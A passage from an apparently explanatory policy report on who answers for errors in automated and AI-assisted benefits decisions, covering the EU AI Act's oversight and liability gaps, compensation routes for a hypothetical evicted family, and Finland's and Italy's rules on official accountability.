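Article 14 names only one psychological tendency, automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier question the choice to make providers responsible for awareness of it. The provider controls the design, such as whether the recommendation appears before or after the evidence. But bias also depends on workload, training and what managers reward, which the agency controls.

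The Act's awareness requirement is also modest. A provider could put a warning about automation bias on the first screen and argue that it had complied, but research on training suggests that people can know about the bias and still show it. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the Act should have regulated the risk of bias directly instead.

Suppose a caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation to stop someone's housing benefit. The vendor had supplied the warning, and the agency had assigned a trained caseworker with the power to override the system. Both can show that they did what the Act required, but the claimant has still lost the money. The Act does not settle whether the vendor, the agency or the caseworker should be held responsible.

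Even if it did, proof would be difficult. The records look the same whether a caseworker weighed the evidence and agreed with a recommendation or just clicked to accept it, and a low override rate does not prove bias either.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the European standards for complying with the Act refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. The requirements could then change as the evidence improves, and the standards could also cover selective adherence, which Article 14 does not mention.

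### Impact assessments, registration and explanations

A public agency must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before it first uses a high-risk benefits system. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that the assessment covers how, how often and for how long the agency will use the system, who the system will affect and how it could harm them. The agency must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must update the assessment when circumstances change.

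The agency sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI systems, but does not have to wait for approval. Article 27 is much weaker than Green's proposal because it requires agencies only to describe their oversight, not to show that it works.

Public agencies must also register their use of the system in the EU database, and may not use a high-risk system that its provider has not registered. The agency's entry includes a summary of the impact assessment. For benefits systems this information is public, so a claimants' organisation could learn that an agency is scoring people before anyone complains, which nobody outside the Dutch government could do in 2013.

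An agency must tell people that it is using a high-risk AI system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, someone who receives a significant adverse decision based on the system's output can ask the agency to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies even when an official took a real part in the decision, which partly fills the gap left by the GDPR. A claimant could learn, for instance, that a model had flagged a change in their savings and that the caseworker had refused the claim because of a missing bank statement, but they would not necessarily learn the model's weights. The right does not apply if the provider correctly claimed the exemption, as the maker of a tool that summarises medical reports might.

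### Fines on public bodies

For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. But Article 99 lets each member state decide whether and how much its own public authorities can be fined. In a country that exempts them, a vendor could be fined millions of euros for a badly designed override, while an agency that forbade its staff to use the override would face no fine.

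The problem is worse when an agency builds its own software, because it then has all the duties of both provider and deployer but may face no fine for breaching any of them. Article 99 also does not list the impact assessment among the duties subject to the €15 million maximum fine, so any penalty for skipping it depends on national law.

Exempting public bodies from fines is defensible. Fines would only move public money around, as in the Dutch case, and could leave an agency less to spend on reviewers. Supervisors can still order an agency to correct a system or stop using it, which would probably protect claimants better than a fine.

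### The timetable and the argument over delay

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including public benefits. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date.

The postponement covers the sections of the Act containing the classification rules and Articles 14, 26 and 27. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter and formally applied from August 2026. But it exists only for high-risk systems, and the article that classifies them does not apply yet, so claimants probably cannot use the right before December 2027 either.

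According to Cooley, systems on the market before the high-risk obligations start to apply come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms. Cooley lists 2030 as a new deadline, although the Act already contained it in 2024.

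| When a benefits system comes into use | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| Before 2 December 2027, with no significant design change | By 2 August 2030 |
| Before 2 December 2027, with a significant design change later | From the change |
| On or after 2 December 2027, as a new type of system | From first use |
| On or after 2 December 2027, but identical to a system already on the EU market | By 2 August 2030 |

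These rules give agencies a reason to launch early. An agency that launches a fraud model in November 2027 gets two years and eight months to comply, while one that launches a new model a month later gets none. The vendor of the first model can also keep selling it unchanged to other agencies. The rules are less clear about a model that its owner retrains every year, because the new weights may or may not count as a significant change in design.

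The case for delay is mainly practical. The technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were both late. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs without justification. They also wanted to reduce the risk that countries would apply the rules differently. A vendor that redesigned its system in 2026 might have had to redesign it again once the standards appeared.

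That argument is much stronger for providers than for agencies. An agency does not need a European standard to train its caseworkers, let them override the system or tell people that it uses AI. Parliament and the Council could have postponed the design requirements and kept at least some of the deployers' duties on the original date. But agencies rely on the provider's instructions, and overseers can do little with a system that was not designed for oversight.

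The delay also leaves applicants at risk. People will apply for benefits throughout these 16 months, and many will deal with older systems until 2030. Data protection law and national administrative law still protect them, but the same kinds of law did not prevent the harm to the Dutch parents.

### From checklists to measured performance

By the time the rules apply, regulators will need a way to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the difficulty of choosing between checklists and experiments. A checklist takes few resources, but an agency could tick every item and still have overseers who miss most errors. Experiments measure what overseers do, but they take far more resources and the results depend on the setting. According to the paper, there is also no clear standard for when an overseer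 recognises automation bias or understands a system well enough.

A rough calculation shows how long it could take to test whether caseworkers catch a system's errors. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that they catch at least half of its wrong recommendations. If they catch 60 out of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is only just good enough. If one file in 20 contains an error, to resemble ordinary work, they must review 2,000 files, which takes about 333 hours at ten minutes each. Running the test in 30 offices would take about 10,000 hours.

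Testing a single office would be cheaper, but it would not show how staff cope in offices with twice the caseload. It would make sense to divide the testing between providers and agencies, as the Act divides their duties. A provider can test its design on hired caseworkers before selling the system, and each agency can run smaller tests on its own staff under their normal workload. Checklists would still be useful for questions that need no experiment, such as whether the override works and who may use it.

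A European standard could settle how much evidence providers need. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing standards for the Act's high-risk requirements at the Commission's request. Once a reference to a standard is published in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow the standard are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In May 2026, drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management were open for public comment, according to Data Protection Report. None of the three was specifically about human oversight, and most of the other standards were still in preparation.

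The standards organisations will therefore make choices that greatly affect claimants, such as whether providers need only warn about automation bias or must show that overseers catch mistakes. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make this work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Claimants' groups need to know that a weak test has been proposed before they can object to it.

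Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, based on the 2024 text of the Act. The European Commission has promised further guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. The Commission's current draft helps an agency work out whether its system is high-risk, but not how many errors its overseers may miss.

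## Compensation in the EU after the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn

The EU AI Act provides for fines but gives nobody a right to damages. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports this criticism from Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act. People harmed by a wrong eligibility decision therefore have to rely on other laws for compensation, which cover different losses.

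Suppose a family applies for housing support of €500 a month. A vendor's model wrongly counts a one-off payment of back wages as regular monthly income and recommends a refusal, and an official approves it. The family wins its appeal six months later and receives the missing €3,000. By then the landlord has evicted the family for falling behind with the rent. Moving, storage and temporary accommodation have cost €2,400. The mother has developed depression, and her therapy and lost pay come to €1,500. The father and children are distressed but not ill.

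### The problem of proof

To get damages for the remaining €3,900 and the distress, the family must usually prove fault, damage and a causal link between them. Damage is the easiest of the three to prove, because the family has receipts and a diagnosis.

Fault is harder to prove because several parties may have made mistakes. The vendor may have trained the model on data from too few people with irregular pay. The agency may have ignored warnings about such cases, or given the official too little time to read the payslips. The vendor and the agency hold the training data, logs and staffing records that would show this. An expert who could interpret them might charge more than the family has lost.

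The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was meant to make such claims easier to prove. It would have changed only the rules of evidence and left national definitions of fault and damage as they were.

Under the proposal, the family could have asked the vendor and the agency for evidence about a high-risk system. If they refused, a court could have ordered them to disclose it, even before the family sued anyone, as long as the known facts made a claim plausible. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the duty in question.

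The proposal also included a rebuttable presumption of causation, under which a court would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the model's output unless the defendant disproved it. The family would still have had to prove the fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and prove that the output caused the damage. The vendor could have been at fault for using inadequate training data, and the agency for ignoring the instructions for use.

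But the proposal might not have helped this family. It excluded cases where AI only gave advice and a person then assessed the situation and acted. The Commission reasoned that the damage could then be traced to the person, so AI made causation no harder to prove. If the official had read the payslips, the exclusion would probably have applied. If the official had just clicked "approve", the family could have argued that there was no human assessment. But it would have needed evidence of how the official worked, and might have had to produce it before getting the proposal's help in proving the rest of its case.

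### The withdrawal and the calls for a replacement

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Euronews (2025) reported that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told MEPs that April that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing new rules. The February announcement followed a summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's future had looked doubtful before then.

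Kroet (2025) reports in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that some MEPs and national governments resisted the withdrawal. Benifei and Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP in charge of the proposal in Parliament's legal affairs committee, asked the Commission to revive an updated version. But Parliament was divided, and in May 2025 its internal market committee rejected the proposal by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*.

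A study published by Parliament that July called instead for strict liability and argued that the original text was worse than no legislation, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). Under strict liability, the family would not have to show which mistake was negligent, whereas the proposal would only have made negligence easier to prove.

The withdrawal became official in October 2025. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) notes that the Commission left open whether it would present a revised proposal or try another approach. Two months later the legal affairs committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*).

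In September 2026, Voss, Benifei and two other MEPs revived the idea by calling for an AI Liability Act, according to Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*. In a debate on 22 October, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the failure of the first proposal on reluctance among national governments and argued that the AI Act and the new product liability law already cover some aspects of liability. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, opposed new rules and called the AI Act a full rulebook, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

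The Commission has not proposed a replacement. Much of the 2026 debate concerns harm that models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic cause during testing. A law written for those cases would do little for the family unless it also applied to public agencies and covered purely financial losses. For now, claims based on fault generally depend on national law, as Baker McKenzie explains.

### Strict liability for defective software

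The EU did adopt the other half of its 2022 package, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove only a defect, damage and a causal link. Unlike the plaintiffs in Michigan, the family would not have to show that the vendor had acted for the state.

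The directive also makes evidence easier to get. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Several presumptions then help with what is still missing:

| What the claimant can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
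| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is too difficult to prove, or both |

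The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The last one suits AI best because the claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the system works.

These disclosure rules apply only to the parties in the lawsuit, so if the family sues only the vendor, national law determines whether it can get the agency's records. The withdrawn proposal would have let courts order others who held the evidence to disclose it.

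### Whether a refused benefit counts as damage

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, except for property and data used for professional purposes. According to a recital, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Pure economic loss means losing money without any injury or damage to property. A wrongly refused benefit is a clear example, so the vendor would not owe the family the €3,000 under this law, even if the agency had never paid it.

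The vendor would probably not owe the €2,400 either, because eviction from a rented home costs a family money but does not damage or destroy anything the family owns.

The mother's depression is different because personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, which the recitals describe as certified harm that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. If she can prove her claim, the vendor must pay the €1,500 for therapy and lost pay, and also compensate her suffering if national law allows it. Covering psychological harm could matter most in countries such as Ireland, where the law has traditionally limited compensation for such harm on its own, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape*. The father and children would get nothing for distress that is not an illness.

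The result is odd. The vendor might have to pay for depression that followed an eviction, but not for the eviction.

Even the mother's claim is uncertain, because the Product Liability Directive defines a defect as a lack of safety, not poor performance. The vendor could argue that a model that misreads income works badly but is not unsafe the way a faulty heater is. She could reply that the directive also treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety required by law, and that the AI Act's rules on accuracy and oversight are meant to protect health as well as fundamental rights. Those rules do not yet apply to benefits systems, and the courts have not settled the question.

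The official's approval is less of an obstacle to compensation under product liability rules than it would have been under the withdrawn proposal. If a defect and someone else's action both cause the damage, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person. The vendor could still argue that the official's decision was the only cause.

The directive may not cover software that an agency builds itself. It treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, but it applies only to commercial activity. The recitals count products made for a publicly funded service as commercial, but it is unclear whether that includes a model built by an agency's own staff, like the one the Dutch benefits office used.

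### Which products and countries the new rules cover

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from 9 December, which many summaries still use. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left unclear whether software was a product. A substantial change, including one made by an update or by the system's continued learning, can bring an older product under the new rules.

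Member states must adopt national laws implementing the revised Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June only Hungary had done so. Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden had published drafts, and some of them may have passed laws since. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, although the responsible department had indicated it would meet the deadline.

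If a country passed its law implementing the directive late, claimants would suffer, because a directive binds governments, not private companies. The family could not rely directly on the directive against the vendor, although courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

### Damages for a breach of data protection law

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial and non-financial damage caused by a breach of that law. It can therefore cover the eviction costs and the distress, which product liability leaves out.

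The agency is normally the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the family's data. The vendor may be a "processor" if it handles the data on the agency's behalf. A processor is liable if it broke the GDPR's duties for processors or ignored the agency's instructions. A vendor that only sold the software and never handled the family's data is generally neither, so the family would have no claim against it under Article 82.

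In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that a claimant must show a breach, actual damage and a causal link. The Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings, and a man who was upset by the result claimed €1,000. The court held that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. In *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* later that year, it held that courts must presume the controller was at fault unless the controller proves otherwise.

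This removes much of the problem of proof. The agency must also be able to show that it took reasonable steps to keep its data accurate, and the family can request a copy of their own data without going to court. If the official only approved the model's output, the agency may also have broken Article 22.

The agency's best defence would be that the data were right and only the decision was wrong. The employer did pay the back wages, so the agency could present the error as a misunderstanding of the housing rules. The family could answer that the model had created a false record of the family's monthly income. If the agency's defence succeeded and the official had properly considered the case, the family might have no breach of the GDPR to rely on.

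Causation could also limit the award. If the family was already three months behind with the rent when it applied, a court might decide that the landlord would have evicted it anyway.

### When a state must pay for breaking EU law

People can also claim damages from a member state that breaks EU law. The principle comes from *Francovich* (1991), in which Italian workers had lost wages when their employers became insolvent. An EU directive required Italy to guarantee such wages, but Italy had not put it into national law.

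The CJEU set out the general conditions in *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996):

- The rule must be intended to give rights to individuals.
- The breach must be sufficiently serious, which usually means that the authority manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its discretion.
- The breach must have directly caused the damage.

How serious a breach is depends partly on how clear the rule was and whether the mistake was excusable. If the authority had little or no discretion, the breach alone may be enough to count as serious. Claimants don't have to prove separately that an official was negligent.

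For the housing family, the main obstacle is finding an EU rule to base the claim on. National law usually determines who gets housing support, and an agency that misapplies it has not necessarily broken EU law. The claim would be stronger if the model had refused a worker from another EU country because of their nationality, since EU law gives such workers equal access to housing benefits.

The AI Act's duties for agencies may eventually provide another basis for compensation, but they might not give individuals the kind of rights a claim requires. In 2022 the CJEU held that EU limits on air pollution do not give individuals such rights, even though the limits exist to protect people's health. A court could take the same view of the Act's duty to assign trained overseers.

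State liability may be more useful if a government fails to put the product liability directive into national law on time. Missing the deadline altogether is a sufficiently serious breach of EU law. If the mother's claim against the vendor failed only because the national law was late, she could seek the same €1,500 from the state.

### National claims against the agency and the vendor

National law is likely to be the most direct way to claim the eviction costs, but the rules differ considerably between countries. In Germany, the public authority usually has to pay when an official negligently breaches a duty owed to the claimant, even if the losses are purely financial. An official who relied on the model after a reasonable check may not have been negligent, so the family might have to show that the agency had organised the work badly, for example by setting an impossible caseload. If the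 official was only negligent, the authority can also refuse to pay for losses that the claimant can recover from someone else, such as the vendor.

In the Netherlands, a court ruling that annuls a decision normally establishes that the decision was unlawful and that the authority is responsible for it. The family would then have less to prove, but Dutch law generally limits damages for late payment to statutory interest. If a court treated the six months without support only as late payment, the family would get interest on the €3,000 but might not recover its €2,400 in eviction costs.

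In Germany, a negligence claim against the vendor would have the opposite weakness. It could cover the mother's depression but not the eviction costs, because the general rule there protects health and property but not purely financial interests. Once the AI Act's duties apply, breaching them could be evidence of fault.

The table uses German law for the national claims:

| Route | Who pays | What the family must prove | What remains uncovered |
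|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The agency | The refusal was wrong | Eviction costs, depression and distress |
| Product liability | The vendor | Unsafe software caused the depression | Support, eviction costs and ordinary distress |
| GDPR Article 82 | The agency, sometimes the vendor | A breach of the GDPR caused the losses | Possibly everything, if the only mistake was about housing law |
| EU state liability | The state | A serious breach of an EU rule that gives the family rights directly caused the losses | Everything, if the agency broke only national law |
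| National claim against the authority | The public authority | An official or the agency negligently breached a duty to the family | Ordinary distress |
| National negligence claim | The vendor | The vendor's negligence caused the depression | Support, eviction costs and ordinary distress |

The family can combine these claims but cannot recover the same loss twice. It should appeal the refusal first, because German law bars damages for losses that the claimant could have prevented by using a legal remedy. Of the claims in the table, only the GDPR claim has a realistic chance of compensating the father and children for their distress.

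An agency that compensates the family may be able to recover some of the money from the vendor, depending on their contract. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a low amount, taxpayers will bear most of the cost of the vendor's mistake.

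## Finnish and Italian laws that keep officials answerable for automated decisions

Section 118 of Finland's Constitution makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of what they do in office. A person harmed by an official's unlawful act can ask for the official to be punished and can seek damages from the official or the public body, as Hirvonen explains in *Just accountability structures* (2023). This official accountability assumes that an official made the decision, but by the late 2010s software was making many such decisions.

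### Why Finland needed new rules

The Finnish tax administration had automated much of its decision-making, and software errors had affected thousands of taxpayers. In November 2019 the deputy parliamentary ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, found the automated procedure unlawful. No sufficiently precise law authorised the procedure or ensured good administration, legal protection and the accountability of officials, according to the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), the bill that led to the present rules.

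The tax administration had answered that "process owners" were accountable for whatever the software decided. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) reports that Sakslin considered this link too indirect to satisfy the Constitution. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had similarly rejected a plan to make one manager answer for the immigration service's automated decisions, calling it formal and artificial. Australia's deeming provisions, which name the head of a department as the legal decision-maker, might have met the same objection in Finland.

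An official cannot fairly answer for an individual automated decision they cannot influence, but Finland still had to keep officials accountable. Siivonen explains in a Finnish master's thesis that lawmakers therefore made them answerable for introducing and maintaining the system.

### When software may decide alone

The new rules took effect on 1 May 2023. According to Finlex's *Administrative law* (2003), a translation of the Administrative Procedure Act from Finland's legal database, software may close a case without a person's approval only if the case needs no case-by-case judgement or an official has already made that judgement. For example, an official might assess whether a jobseeker had a good reason to leave a job, and software could then calculate the benefit.

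Finnish law requires the software to follow "processing rules" that a person has written in advance, so learned models cannot make automated decisions. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, German law also limits full automation to cases that involve no discretion, but lets the system learn from data.

Despite the ban on automating judgement, the Finnish government's explanation is that agencies may automate a matter even where the law leaves much room for interpretation, if they always decide cases of that type in the same way. The KEHA Centre, a state agency that supports Finland's employment services, cited this explanation in a decision published in October 2024 on automating statements about jobseekers' entitlement to unemployment benefit. Under this approach, officials exercise their discretion once, when they write the rule, and someone with unusual circumstances depends on another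 rule to take their case out of the automated process. The KEHA Centre's rule sends a case to an official if the jobseeker adds an unprompted statement when given a chance to comment, whereas Michigan's software generally ignored what people wrote.

The KEHA Centre also treats the criteria for sending a case to an official as processing rules. Under that interpretation, Finland could not use a model like the Dutch one to choose which applications officials check while software approves the rest.

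An automated decision must state that software made it. People must be able to ask the agency for a free review of every part of the decision, unless the software granted what they asked for and the decision affects nobody else. Under the general law, an official must handle the review. An exception lets Finnish Customs use software to decide some reviews, but the software can only approve the request.

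### The path to a deployment decision

Before an agency starts using an automated procedure, it must make a formal deployment decision. Finlex's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), an amendment to the Act on Information Management in Public Administration, sets out the duties before and after that decision:

| Stage | What the agency must do | Who answers for it |
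|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Record who is responsible for each duty | The people listed in the record |
| Writing the rules | Document how the rules prevent discrimination, establish the facts, let people comment and provide reasons | The person who approves the document and must check that it is lawful |
| Testing | Check, before launch and after every change, that the software matches the documents | A named person responsible for quality assurance |
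| Deciding to deploy | State the legal grounds, the documents relied on and the planned start date | The decision-maker, whom the decision names |
| Publishing | Put the decision and the main facts about the automation online | Whoever has this task in the record |
| Monitoring | Check that results are correct, fix errors without delay and document them | A named person responsible for quality control and errors |

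For at least five years after each case, the agency must be able to show which rules the software applied and where a person took part. That is much longer than the six-month minimum for logs under the EU AI Act.

These duties would have been useful in Australia, where claimants needed the government's internal papers to find out who had known that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful. Under the Finnish rules, a particular person would have had to approve the averaging rule as lawful and date the approval. That person might still have made an honest mistake, but it would have been clear who was responsible for checking the law.

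Many of the people who develop public IT systems are ordinary employees of public bodies rather than civil servants, so the law applies the criminal rules for civil servants to them too, except for removal from office. It does not mention programmers who work for a vendor. If an agency buys its software, it can name the person who tested it, but the people who wrote the code may answer only to the vendor.

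### A housing allowance that ends automatically

Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, makes automated decisions on several benefits. One of its deployment decisions, *Yleisen asumistuen automaattipäätökset, kun asiakkaat eivät ole toimittaneet asumistuen vuositarkistushakemusta määräaikaan mennessä* (2024), covers people who do not return the form for the annual review of their housing allowance.

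About two months before the review is due, Kela sends a letter asking for the form and warning that the allowance will end without it. If the form has not arrived five days before the payment date, software ends the allowance and issues a written decision. People who have opted out of paper post receive it only in their online account.

Kela says the decision needs no judgement because it rests on clear facts. It is usually clear whether a form has arrived, but it may not be clear why one is missing. The software may be unable to distinguish a tenant in hospital from one who has moved abroad. Michigan's software also treated a missing reply as decisive, though Kela's does not accuse anyone of fraud. Kela's processing rules send some cases to an official, but those rules are in a separate document, so someone reading the decision cannot tell whether a hospital stay is one of the exceptions.

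The decision names the head of Kela's development unit as the person who approved the deployment. It also confirms that Kela tested the procedure, checked the language of the letters and appointed people responsible for quality, but it does not name them. The division of tasks is in a separate document. A tenant can therefore see who approved the deployment but not who approved the rule that ended the allowance.

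Tenants who lose their allowance can appeal to an appeal board and then to the Insurance Court, but nobody can appeal against the deployment decision. Kela's document quotes the requirement for a free review by the agency but describes only these outside appeals. Kela may meet the requirement by correcting its own decision when it receives an appeal, as it normally can, but the document does not explain this.

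After launch, Kela monitors quality mainly by having staff review a random sample of automated decisions, but it does not say how many. If a fault affected 1% of decisions, a sample of 50 would include an affected case only about 40% of the time, compared with about 95% for a sample of 300. The reviewer would also have to recognise the fault, and someone who only checks decisions against the written rules will not notice if a rule itself is unlawful.

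Other Kela documents suggest that deployment decisions can become routine paperwork. Kela's *Lapsilisän automaattinen myöntöpäätös* (2024), on granting child benefit once Kela learns of a birth, contains almost the same legal reasoning as the decision on ending housing allowance, although wrongly ending a housing allowance can do far more harm than granting child benefit. Kela published another decision, on pensioners' housing allowance, with the start date left as "x.x.2024". The similar wording gives readers little evidence of what Kela examined in each case, though it does not prove that the testing was poor.

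The timing of deployment decisions also raises doubts, because for existing systems they recorded choices Kela had made years earlier. In April 2021 the Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of official actions, found that Kela had no legal basis for its automated decisions. Kela nevertheless introduced another automated procedure in May 2022, a year before the new law took effect. That procedure ends or adjusts housing allowance when someone receives a pension, according to Kela's *Myönnetyn eläke- tai kuntoutusetuuden perusteella tehtävä automaattinen yleisen asumistuen lakkautus- tai oikaisupäätös* (2024). The law gave existing systems 18 months to comply, and Kela dated this deployment decision 18 October 2024, less than two weeks before the period ended.

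Finnish Customs is more cautious. Software made 96% of its roughly 3.76 million decisions in 2022, but with a few exceptions, Customs automates only decisions that give people what they asked for. If Customs does not accept a declaration, an official hears the person and makes the decision. Applying this approach to benefits would require more staff, but an official would consider each case before someone lost an allowance over a missing form.

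### Italy's rule that the person remains responsible

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 took effect on 10 October that year. Its Article 14 lets public bodies use AI only to support administrative decisions. The person using it must keep the power to decide and "remains the only one responsible" for the decisions and procedures in which they used it.

Finland lets fixed-rule software make decisions on its own and holds the people who design and supervise it accountable. In Italy, a person must stay in charge of any decision that involves AI and is accountable for it. The Italian law uses the EU AI Act's definition of AI, so its Article 14 probably does not cover fixed-rule software like Robodebt's.

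Article 14 does not make clear who "the person" is. Under Italian administrative law, one official may run the procedure while another signs the decision. If an AI summary misleads the first and the second relies on it, the article gives no clear way to divide responsibility between them. It also does not specify whether the responsibility is disciplinary, financial or criminal. The word "only" may simply mean that nobody can blame the software. The article probably does not free the agency from paying damages, because Article 28 of the Italian Constitution extends officials' civil liability to the state and public bodies.

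Article 14 requires public bodies to take technical, organisational and training measures to ensure that staff use AI responsibly, but they must do so with their existing resources. The law does not set a minimum amount of training or specify how long an official should have for each case.

Respect for the official's decision-making power implies a right to reject the AI's suggestion. Australia's rule that aged-care assessors must accept their tool's result would be hard to reconcile with this right. But Article 14 does not require a working override function or protect officials who use it often. From December 2027, the EU AI Act's rules on overseers will fill part of this gap for benefits systems.

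Finland's deployment rules leave a gap because they do not apply when an official makes the final decision. At PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, software drafts some decisions that an official then checks and finalises, and the office does not count these as automated. Mäntylä and colleagues note that machine-learning models may also assist officials in Finland. An agency could therefore use a language model to draft refusals without making a deployment decision, and the official who signed them would be personally accountable.

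### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes the danger that a person with little control over an automated system will be blamed when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Attention focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

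An Italian caseworker could end up in the same position if, with ten minutes for each case, they trusted an incomplete AI summary of a medical file and wrongly refused home care. The agency would have chosen the tool and set the workload, but Article 14 singles out the caseworker as responsible, on the assumption that someone with authority over a decision also has control over it. By Sterz and colleagues' standard, the caseworker would have had the power to decide but might not have known enough to decide well.

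For fully automated decisions, Finland's approach is fairer because it holds responsible the people who can prevent an error from reaching thousands of people, which a caseworker at the end of the process cannot do. The person who approves a processing rule can reject it, and the person who decides on deployment can delay the launch.

Responsibility for monitoring is more of a concern. The law requires the agency to name someone to oversee quality and errors, but does not guarantee that person enough staff or the power to switch the system off. If managers allow time to check only 50 decisions a month, the quality controller could become a new crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little power to prevent. An agency could reduce this risk by giving the controller the authority to suspend the software and by recording who decides how many decisions are checked.

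Italy could borrow from Finland by requiring agencies to name the people who select an AI tool, test it and set caseloads. The caseworker would still answer for ignoring a fact plainly in the file, but would no longer be the only person the law identifies.

### Whether the threat of punishment hides errors

Even holding the right people accountable may not make a system safer. Hirvonen cites safety research from fields such as medicine and transport suggesting that people report fewer mistakes when they fear punishment. Railway staff in one study were reluctant to tell their superiors about incidents and wanted a confidential way to report them. Punishing an individual can also end an inquiry too early, because accidents in complex systems usually have several causes.

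Safety researchers propose a "just culture", in which people can report mistakes without fear but still answer for serious misconduct. EU aviation law already does this by protecting staff who report safety problems, except in cases of wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

The Finnish automation rules have no such protection. The person responsible for quality control must document every error that could affect a decision, and that record might help prosecutors show that the same person had failed to catch the error earlier. Hiding the error would be a further breach of duty, but someone unsure whether a strange result is an error may be tempted not to examine it closely.

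Hirvonen, who assessed the draft law, does not conclude that Finland should abandon personal accountability. Clear duties expose officials to liability but also protect them, because officials who have done what the law requires can prove it. Hirvonen sees no real conflict with a just culture as long as only more serious acts lead to criminal liability, and suggests adjusting the threshold for that liability if necessary. Finnish criminal law is stricter than the aviation rule, since it punishes even negligent breaches of official duty unless they are minor. Parliament could protect people who promptly report their own mistakes in automated systems, with the same exceptions as in aviation.

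Personal accountability may also be mostly symbolic, as Hirvonen warns. Many people from different organisations contribute to a system, so it can be hard to prove that one person's act caused the harm. The Finnish records should make this easier by showing who approved each rule, but they cannot show whether a more careful test would have found the fault. For someone who has lost a housing allowance, the agency's duty to fix errors without delay is probably more useful than a prosecution.

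The most important gap in Finnish law is that the deployment rules do not cover AI that drafts or recommends decisions. Extending the rules to these tools would make the people who introduce the tools answerable, along with the officials who sign the decisions. The Finnish Ministry of Justice (2025) has begun a preliminary study of AI in administrative procedure, with an interim report due by the end of 2026, and will consider afterwards whether new legislation is needed.

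## Canadian and US rules that scale human review to the stakes

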